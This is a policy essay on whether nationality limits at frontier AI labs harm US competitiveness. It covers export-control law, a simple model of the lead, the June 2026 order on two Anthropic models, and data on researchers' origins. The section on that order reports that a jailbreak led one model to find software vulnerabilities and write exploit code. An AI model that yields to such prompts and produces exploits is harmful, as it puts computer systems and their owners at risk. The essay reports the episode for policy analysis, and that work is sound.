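# Does barring foreign nationals from frontier AI labs hurt national competitiveness, and does AI-run research change the answer?

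## Nationality limits, export rules and the contest over AI

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the most capable AI models and hire researchers from all over the world. A nationality-based limit restricts who can access their research, models or secrets based on citizenship or immigration status. Americans who favour such limits worry mostly about China. A foreign researcher at an American lab learns things that Chinese labs would like to know, and she may take that knowledge home or be pressured to hand it over. Opponents argue that researchers like her are part of the reason American labs are ahead, and that if she can't do her work in the United States, she may do it in China. Both sides can be right about the same person, so individual cases of spying or immigrant success don't settle the argument.

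Trump administration officials floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to a news report cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026). Industry objections kept the proposal out of an executive order in June 2026. That same month, the Commerce Department briefly required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. China has similar worries about its own technology. Officials there met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

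### What a lab's staff can reach

The most valuable thing in a lab is the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes copying it out of the building hard but possible (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief who copies it gets the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can modify the model at will. Only a few employees are able to move raw weights.

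Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab get more capability from the same computing power, such as a model design, a sequence of training steps or a piece of practical know-how. Toner told the senators that such a secret often fits into a few sentences and that researchers frequently carry it in their heads from one employer to the next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research institute RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares stealing these methods with stealing a model's weights. A thief who steals weights has one working model at once, while a thief who steals a method still has to train a model but can use the method in every later one too. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication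 could have made each of its later language models more useful.

A stolen method is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. It also becomes less useful over time, sometimes within weeks, because other labs discover the same thing independently. China's leading developers have strong engineers and some computing power, so they are among those who would benefit from a stolen method.

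People disagree about how many such secrets the labs still hold. In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck doubted that there were many. He pointed out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite being built with less computing power and worse data. But he conceded that the developers of open-weight models have probably relied a good deal on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small gap in capability may therefore hide a larger gap in methods.

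Staff can also use models that the public cannot. According to Buck, OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Someone who can query an unreleased model but cannot copy its weights may still be able to train another model on its answers, use it on a rival's research problems, or report what it can do. Internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards than public ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, described these models as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. Access to them is more valuable when labs wait longer to release them. In May 2026 Buck thought that competition was pushing labs to release models soon after training them, but he expected the delay to grow again if one lab pulled well ahead by using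 its own AI for research.

Rivals can also benefit from experimental results, including disappointing ones. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Buck believes OpenAI's staff also learned early that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself produce massive gains. A rival who hears of a result like that can skip the experiments, which saves computing power and matters most to a country short of chips.

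Buck guessed that, overall, working inside a frontier lab is about as informative as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. He was considering what would help someone trying to make AI safe, and comparing insiders with a well-connected American outsider who already hears a lot of gossip. A Chinese developer wants different information and starts with different knowledge, so the figure could be too low or too high for them.

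### The deemed-export rule

US export law can treat a conversation in California as an export to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, defines releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether or not it is written down.

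Suppose a lab hires an engineer to help design its own AI chips. The engineer is a Chinese citizen living in California on a temporary work visa, and the lab would need a licence to send the design information to China. The lab then has to work through the following steps.

1. It checks whether the information falls under the regulations at all. Published material does not, and neither do the results of fundamental research or the contents of a university's catalogue courses. The engineer may read any published paper on chip design. The lab's own unpublished designs do fall under the rules.
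2. It checks whether she is a foreign person. In the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, Congress defined the term to cover anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" such as a refugee. A temporary visa does not take her out of the definition.
3. It considers what would count as a release. Reading the design on a colleague's screen is enough, and so is talking it over at lunch. No file has to leave the building.
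4. It identifies the country. BIS assigns the release to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, in her case China.
5. It asks whether the same information would need a licence to go to that country. If not, she can start work. Here it would, so the lab needs either a licence or an exception. Exceptions exist for nationals of some partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable one covers Chinese nationals.
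6. It applies, and keeps her away from the designs while it waits.

Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), each licence application covers one person. The lab submits the foreign employee's passport, visa, work authorisation and a résumé with every gap explained. It also submits a technology control plan, which sets out its procedures for controlling who can access which technology. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and the lab accepts the licence conditions. One standard condition is a yearly report on whether her job or immigration status has changed.

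If the engineer receives a green card halfway through the project, she no longer needs the licence and BIS stops asking for the reports, although her knowledge, family and contacts in China have not changed. Permanent residents are exempt because Congress excluded them, along with citizens, from the definition of a foreign person. Congress took the list of "protected individuals" from the part of immigration law that forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status. The rule therefore depends on whether a person has a settled legal status in the country, which is at best a rough guide to whether she would pass on a secret.

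Citizenship can be just as rough a guide. If the engineer had become a Canadian citizen after leaving China, BIS would normally treat the release as an export to Canada. When someone's status is uncertain, officials following BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance look at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country counts. The separate American rules on arms exports are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the college's own researchers, explains that a release under those rules counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. A release to the Canadian engineer would therefore also count as an export to China.

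It is less clear how much of a frontier lab's work the deemed-export rule covers. An unpublished training method can fall under the regulations without needing a licence, because BIS requires one only where another part of the rules calls for it. Anthropic's two models had been under no export restriction before June 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2026, Part 734 still contained a provision on AI model weights from the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, although the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

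An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can explain how to make a chemical weapon may also receive controlled information from its answers, even if the model itself is not export-controlled. Labs in other industries could log who opened which file. For AI labs, Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts and the models' responses.

### Entering the country, taking the job, reaching the asset

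The engineer needs separate permissions to enter the United States, to work there and to see the chip designs. BIS asks for proof of her visa and work authorisation before it considers giving her access to the designs, and its licence lapses if either one lapses. But a visa gives her no right to the technology. People who argue about "keeping foreign nationals out of AI" often treat these permissions as one, although restricting one has quite different effects from restricting another.

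If the government refuses a foreign researcher entry, every American employer loses her, including universities and companies with no secrets worth stealing. A ban on hiring by frontier labs would let her work elsewhere in the country, perhaps at a university that publishes what she finds. Restricting her access to particular assets does the least harm when her work does not depend on them. Many researchers could probably do their jobs without permission to copy model weights, but it is hard to see how someone could help improve a training method that her colleagues are not allowed to discuss with her.

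Weights and methods also need different protection. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers and restrict access to a handful of people. Methods turn up in code, documents, chat channels and conversation, so a rule that kept them from foreign staff would have to cover much of the lab's everyday work. Limits on entry to the United States also don't affect staff overseas. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, where a British engineer counts as a foreign person under American rules but doesn't need an American visa.

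### Competitiveness as a lead

Whether a nationality limit harms competitiveness depends on what "competitiveness" means. Here it means the lead, measured as how many months of progress, at a stated pace, one country's best AI is ahead of another's. Leads are often estimated this way. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cited experts who put China seven to ten months behind the United States. That estimate came after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek and does not measure the gap today.

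How many months a stolen technique is worth depends on the pace of progress used to measure it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves the requirement is worth about eight months of progress in methods. But labs have also been increasing the computing power they use for training roughly fivefold a year. Together, the two trends increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, doubling it about every three months. Measured against that combined growth, the same technique is worth about three months. If AI research speeds up, a six-month lead will represent more progress than it does now.

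A nationality limit could lengthen the lead and still be bad policy, because the lead leaves out other things that matter. One is sales, since a country can have the best model while another sells more. In the same chapter of the U.S. Code, Congress tied American technological leadership to success in global markets and required officials to keep evaluating how export controls affect both. The lead also does not measure how well an army uses the AI it has, or whether the country in front uses its extra months to make its systems safe. Nor does it account for unfairness to the people excluded, most of whom would never have leaked anything.

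With that said, the effect of a limit on the lead comes down to one line:

**change in lead = S − H − R**

S is the progress the rival doesn't make because the limit reduces leaks of secrets. H is the progress lost at home, and R is the progress the rival gains from the people the limit excludes. All three are measured in months of progress at the same pace and over the same period, such as the two years after the rule begins. The lead is the home country's position minus the rival's. The limit sets the home country back by H. It moves the rival forward by R and holds the rival back by S. So the limit lengthens the lead only if S is larger than H and R combined.

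As a hypothetical example, suppose a limit stops leaks that would have saved the rival three months, slows research at home by a month and a half, and drives away people who then save the rival half a month. The lead grows by one month. If the limit stops only half as much leakage, with everything else the same, the lead shrinks by half a month.

S includes only leaks that the limit prevents, so a secret that hackers would have stolen anyway adds nothing to it. A researcher who moves to Toronto instead of San Francisco adds to H but little or nothing to R. One who leaves an American lab for a Chinese one adds to both, and she adds to R through the secrets she already knows as well as her skill. Dismissing current staff could therefore be riskier than declining to hire new ones, even if the two groups were equally talented.

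The sizes of S, H and R depend on who does the research. In the first scenario, human researchers remain essential, however much AI systems help them. In the second, AI systems choose, run and interpret most of the experiments.

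## Define the restriction: who is kept from what

Nobody can estimate S, H or R until the restriction's terms are written down. "Restrict foreign nationals" could mean refusing visas to Chinese doctoral students or keeping one British engineer away from one file. The rule's drafters have to decide which people it covers, what it keeps them from, which legal power it uses and how anyone gets an exception.

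### The choices a drafter makes

The widest rule covers everyone who is not a US citizen. A rule for "foreign persons", the category in export law, exempts green-card holders and refugees. A country-specific rule covers only citizens of listed countries, and its drafter has to decide whether to exempt green-card holders from those countries. Here is how simple versions of these three rules would apply to five people who might work for a frontier lab.

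| Person | All non-citizens | "Foreign persons" | All Chinese citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in California on a work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen in California with a green card | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Chinese, in California on a work visa | Yes | Yes | No |
| British citizen in a London office | Yes | Yes | No |
| US citizen who grew up in China | No | No | No |

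Suppose the worry is that Chinese officials will pressure a researcher through her parents. Four of these five people could well have parents in China, and none of the three rules covers exactly those four.

The choice of asset also changes how many people a rule affects. A rule about model weights affects only the few employees who can move them, while a rule about a finished model that the lab sells also affects its customers, who far outnumber its staff. A rule could instead restrict access to a building, a research project or computing power.

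Congress can restrict access by statute, BIS can do so by regulation, and an agency that owns a laboratory can decide whom to let in. The quickest tool is an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and broader public restrictions often followed. The letters let officials act within a day, but the department does not publish them, so other companies cannot read a rule that may soon apply to them too.

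Officials can also restrict access without issuing an order. In June 2026 they asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That arrangement restricted access by organisation, not nationality.

Exceptions can matter more than the rule. A lab might have to apply for a licence for each person, or officials might approve a list of organisations and everyone who works for them. Some exceptions depend on conduct, so two colleagues with the same nationality can be treated differently. Just Security notes that the arms-export rules let a company make certain transfers if it has screened the employee for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.

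### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

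Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials on Friday 12 June. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply (published in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

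The directive was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times ran its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because he explicitly included deemed exports, the requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

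Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence for a particular item if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited this risk (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

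Officials feared the intelligence services of a few countries, but their rule applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear a factual basis. But they knew of no precedent for using such a fear to justify requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for the next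 four days a foreign researcher at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but needed a licence for Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored access the next day.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls as a last resort, after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic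 had an obvious interest in reaching this result, but if it is right, the order didn't keep this technique from China. The comparison also doesn't address a second concern. According to an unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials suspected that a China-linked group had already got into Mythos.

The settlement had little to do with the nationality of Anthropic's employees or users. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, joint research and work on a shared industry standard. Officials may have chosen a nationality rule mainly because export law let them act that day. The executive order President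 Trump had signed earlier in the month gave them no way to stop a release.

This makes the episode weak evidence about the effect of excluding foreign researchers. It lasted 18 days and cut off the public as well as the staff. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released in August, five senators pointed out that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise probably reflects investors' hopes for the lab's sales more than any change in the American lead.

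It is also unclear whether the department had the power to do this. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends it a prompt and gets an answer, without receiving the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's lawyers also pointed to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS could already regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The withdrawal left the legal question open, and Just Security warned that officials could take similar action against any lab's future models. The remote-access argument would be weaker for a lab whose foreign employees can view source code, because releasing source code to a foreign person has long counted as a deemed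 export.

### "Foreign national" or "foreign person"

Accounts of the order differ on whom it covered. Lutnick wrote "foreign person" in quotation marks, which suggests he meant the legal term. Anthropic announced that it had to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Albergotti described the order as limiting the models to US citizens.

Under the letter's wording, an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who is an Indian citizen with a green card could have kept using both models, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person. Under either of the other descriptions, she would have lost access. Reports that a lab "must exclude its foreign nationals" may therefore overstate how many employees are affected, and a reader needs the text of the order to know the number.

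Anthropic's statement mentioned only foreign nationals, but the letter required a licence both for transfers to foreign persons and for exports to any destination abroad. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first report of the order, described both requirements. On a plain reading, an American citizen working in London would have lost access because of her location.

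The legal term is fairly easy to apply to staff in the United States. Employers there must check that each new hire may work in the country, so they already hold documents that largely show who is a foreign person. Anthropic had no similar documents for its customers, and it said hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5. An order covering only employees would have raised far fewer practical problems, though it would have disrupted research more relative to the number of people it covered.

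### The proposal to bar foreign lab staff

The ban on foreign employees at AI labs that officials floated before the June executive order would have resembled that narrower order. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from The Information, a technology news site. Just Security's summary of that site's report leaves open whether the ban would have covered all foreigners or only some nationalities, whether green-card holders would have kept their access, and whether "frontier models" included those already on sale.

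The companies' objection was about recruitment. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026), citing The Information, reports that after the Anthropic order Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reported that in the days before the order the industry had been trying to keep foreign researchers working on the most advanced models. Labs want the widest choice of staff and would make this argument whether or not it was true, so it needs checking against evidence on who does their research.

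The administration was also considering a softer approach. About a week before the Anthropic letter, the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. This help could include assistance with vetting personnel. Vetting would let labs keep foreign researchers whom investigators had cleared, while the floated ban, as reported, would have excluded them because of their nationality.

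### Rules since July 2026

No public order since July seems to bar foreign staff from frontier labs' models, but officials have continued to control access less formally. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating in July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August the administration had a new process for advanced models, but Tucker (2026) found in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the details were confidential. The five senators asked that month whether officials intended to use export controls again on foreign nationals inside the United States, and how they would avoid disrupting the work of foreign employees who posed no security risk.

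BIS published a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. Because the test is where the company is based, a Chinese citizen who works for an American company does not trigger the rule, while a German engineer at a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore works for a restricted company. The rule regulates the chips and what data centres do with them, so BIS did not have to treat each remote session as an export.

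Immigration rules can keep researchers out without mentioning AI. The Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, but a federal judge blocked it. Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that officials have since proposed a fee of $103,265 on some petitions and an end to the 60-day period in which foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job. Anthropic, which had 219 H-1B approvals between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, warned investors in October that the government might single out its staff for visa action because of the company's views on AI policy. A large fee would be a poor way to protect secrets, since it applies regardless of a worker's nationality or job and does nothing about people already inside the lab.

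### A rule for one country: the national laboratories

The June order applied to nearly all foreigners but to only two models. Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah want a rule that would apply to citizens of one country and cover almost everything inside the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, whose work ranges from AI to nuclear security.

In January 2026 Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to stop giving Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology", MeriTalk reported. They were particularly concerned about the Genesis Mission, a project to build an AI and supercomputing platform for scientific research. The laboratories had approved access for 3,200 Chinese nationals in the 2024 fiscal year.

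Cotton and Lee wrote again in June with figures for 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). They counted about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals had also used the laboratories' shared research facilities, in person or remotely, more than 5,000 times. One researcher could be counted several times, so the figures don't give the number of people involved. They also don't show how many visitors saw anything sensitive. The senators asked the department whether Chinese nationals could reach export-controlled technology.

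In March 2025 the two senators also introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, a bill that would restrict access to the laboratories for nationals of adversarial countries, a wider group than the Chinese nationals in the January letter. A statute would be harder to undo than a departmental policy, which the next energy secretary could reverse.

The January letter's signatories argued against relying on individual vetting because more Chinese nationals arrive than the department can vet, and investigators may miss ties to the Communist Party. They also argued that an honest researcher may later have to hand over what she knows because the regime can compel her. In June, Cotton and Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services on request. Possible compulsion is a serious argument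 for a rule based on citizenship, because vetting examines a person's past, and a clean record offers little protection if the Chinese government can compel her later.

But none of the usual definitions quite fits the argument. By the senators' reasoning, a Chinese citizen with a green card is still a risk, but a "foreign person" rule wouldn't cover her. A former Chinese citizen who now holds a Canadian passport is no longer a citizen under the law they cite, but officials could still threaten her parents in Shanghai. The law's practical effect on a person depends on how much pressure officials can put on them.

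Past staff moves are also hard to interpret. MeriTalk mentioned a private intelligence report that counted 162 Chinese nationals, about five a year, who went to Chinese universities and research institutions between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their moves show one way knowledge can reach China, but not how much of it was secret or what the laboratory gained from their work.

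The proposal would also be hard to extend to frontier labs. The Energy Department can set conditions of entry for government-owned laboratories but has no such control over Anthropic or OpenAI, so a similar ban there would need export law, a new statute or the companies' agreement.

### Errors to look for in a draft rule

Drafters can check whether a rule covers more people than they intended by comparing the danger they describe with the people their definition includes. In June the stated danger was military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the definition also covered employees and customers from allies such as Britain and Canada, as the advocacy group ARI's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* pointed out. Helen Toner told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the problem because it cut off allied governments just when they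 were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. The exemptions of 26 June fixed some of this for Mythos 5, but they came two weeks late. Drafters who expect to exempt allied nationals or a lab's own staff can write the exemption into the first version.

The same rule can miss the people it is meant to stop. If a China-linked group did get into Mythos, as suspected, its members are unlikely to have given their real names and nationalities at sign-up. A rule that bars foreign persons stops such a group only if the company can tell who is behind an account. Inside a lab, a "foreign person" rule does not cover a Chinese citizen with a green card, and no nationality rule covers an American employee who sells secrets for money. Drafters can broaden the definition, but each addition also brings in more people who would never have leaked anything.

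Some rules are impossible for a company to follow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, lists places where a restricted model may be running unnoticed. A company's sales software or a foreign contractor's AI agent may send requests to it automatically, and some software switches to the newest model without anyone choosing it. Suppose an American bank uses a coding tool from a small software company, and the tool sends requests to Fable 5. When one of the bank's programmers in Toronto uses the tool, Anthropic receives only a request from the software company. To obey the June order, all three firms would have had to share information about nationality, and Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply.

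A published rule with a start date would give firms time to build such checks. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that BIS could place models above stated technical thresholds in an existing category of the export regulations, so that every developer would know in advance what concerned the government. When the definition is unclear, a company facing criminal penalties has good reason to exclude too many people, as Anthropic did with its customers in June. A lab that feared another such letter might turn down foreign researchers for any job near a frontier model, including green-card holders whom the rule would not cover.

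## Estimate the research lost at home

A lab loses more research when it shuts out more people than a rule requires. An estimate of H, the progress lost at home, therefore starts with everyone who would stop working on frontier AI because of the rule, including exempt people who leave anyway or never apply. These people are then weighted by how much they contribute, because a lab that can carry on without ten junior engineers might have to drop a project if it lost one particular person. Subtracting the work that replacements would do gives the share of research labour lost, and the last step is to convert that share into months of progress.

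Labs don't publish their researchers' nationalities, and no country has expelled half of its AI researchers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from conference authors, university students and scientists from a century ago.

### Where AI researchers studied and where they work

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools helped process the data, and people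 checked the results.

Ma and Yang define a researcher's country of origin as the country where she earned her first degree. By that definition, 57% of the 2025 authors came from China and 13% from the United States. The study continues a series begun by another think tank, MacroPolo, so they could compare their results with those from 2022.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
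| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates in the US for each US graduate in China | 46 | 30 |
| Top-ranked institution | Google | Peking University |

The United States still gains far more of these people than it loses. In the 2025 sample it had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Ma and Yang describe the 30-to-1 ratio as a flow, but it compares where people work now with where they first studied, perhaps twenty years ago, so it doesn't show how many moved in 2025.

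The American share of authors fell, but NeurIPS has grown, so the United States could still employ more of them than it did in 2022. The 2022 edition also used a much smaller random sample, which makes its percentages less precise. The 2025 figures will be skewed if researchers who keep full career histories on OpenReview differ from those who don't.

The most useful number for estimating H is the share of US-based authors who came from abroad, which can be calculated from the published percentages. Authors with US first degrees make up 13% of the sample, and 89% of them work in the United States, so authors who both took their first degrees and work there are about 12% of the sample. All US-based authors make up 34%, so roughly two-thirds of them must have taken their first degrees in another country.

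The same arithmetic gives only an upper limit on the share of US-based authors who studied in China. About 18% of the sample studied in China and now works outside it. If all of them worked in the United States, they would make up about half of US-based authors. The true share must be lower, because some work in Singapore, Britain or elsewhere. Ma and Yang report that the share rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even as more Chinese graduates stayed in China.

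### From conference authors to lab staff

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect guide to who works at a frontier lab. Labs don't publish their most valuable methods, so a researcher who knows many of them may not have published a conference paper in years. Engineers who keep a training run going for months may never publish one. Counting authors also gives a student with one paper the same weight as the head of a research programme.

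The mismatch probably differs between the two countries. Chinese AI research still relies mainly on universities and public institutes, while American companies take part in a wider range of work, according to the Chinese business outlet 财新网's report on an index of AI papers, *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). Peking University's rise to the top of the Carnegie ranking may therefore be a poor guide to how Chinese companies compare with Google.

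Conference data don't include citizenship, so country of first degree stands in for it. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) notes that analysts sometimes use this proxy when they have nothing better. It can misclassify people in either direction. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American, while a Tsinghua graduate who became a US citizen ten years ago counts as Chinese, even though a limit on foreign nationals wouldn't apply to her.

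Other estimates have a similar problem. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That is close to the two-thirds that the Carnegie percentages imply. But it does not mean that 70% would lose access under a "foreign person" rule, because the figure includes green-card holders, naturalised citizens and, on a literal reading, Americans who studied abroad.

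The same article states that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions, citing MacroPolo. This cannot be true of the NeurIPS authors, because Ma and Yang found that 57% of the Chinese graduates among them already worked in China in 2022, and 69% did in 2025. Using the 72% figure to estimate H would overstate the number of Chinese graduates in the United States by more than a factor of two.

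The Economist found that 15% of the people OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes a Washington Post article. The summary also mentions a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab, half of whom came from China. The figures differ so much partly because the first covers everyone who worked on a product, while the second covers a team Meta picked for its research talent. If Chinese researchers are a larger share of a lab's senior staff than of the whole company, a headcount will underestimate what the lab would lose without them.

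Visa records are not much better. Rahman reported 219 H-1B approvals for Anthropic over six years, but that figure counts petitions, and one person can need several. It also leaves out everyone on other kinds of visa.

A rule that keeps people from entering the country would also keep out some future founders of AI companies, a loss that counts of lab staff don't include. Of the fifty AI start-ups that Forbes considered most promising in 2019, 66% had an immigrant founder, and CSET estimates that 72% of those founders first came on student visas. IFP's *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025) cites both figures in arguing for more skilled immigration. Without those immigrants, Americans would presumably have founded some of the same companies. But no data set counts the students who were refused visas and would otherwise have founded companies in the United States.

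### Finding replacements

A lab that loses a foreign researcher will try to hire a replacement. Whether this reduces H depends on where the replacement comes from. If OpenAI hires an American from Anthropic, the loss moves to Anthropic and the country recovers nothing. If it hires an American who was improving advertisements at a technology company, and the excluded researcher takes the advertising job, frontier research recovers some of what it lost. Much of the replacement within two years would have to come from swaps like this, since training a research scientist takes longer.

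IFP offers some evidence that suitable people are scarce. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of computer research scientists employed in the United States grew by 73%, and their average pay grew by 27%, four times the national rate. Pay and employment usually rise together like that when employers want more people than they can find. But these numbers are old and cover a much broader occupation than frontier AI research.

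The rule would also shrink the usual pool of new researchers. American universities award most of their computer science doctorates to people born abroad, and 87% of the foreign students who finished one in 2017 intended to stay in the country. A lab barred from hiring foreign persons would recruit from a minority of each graduating class, in competition with every other lab under the same rule.

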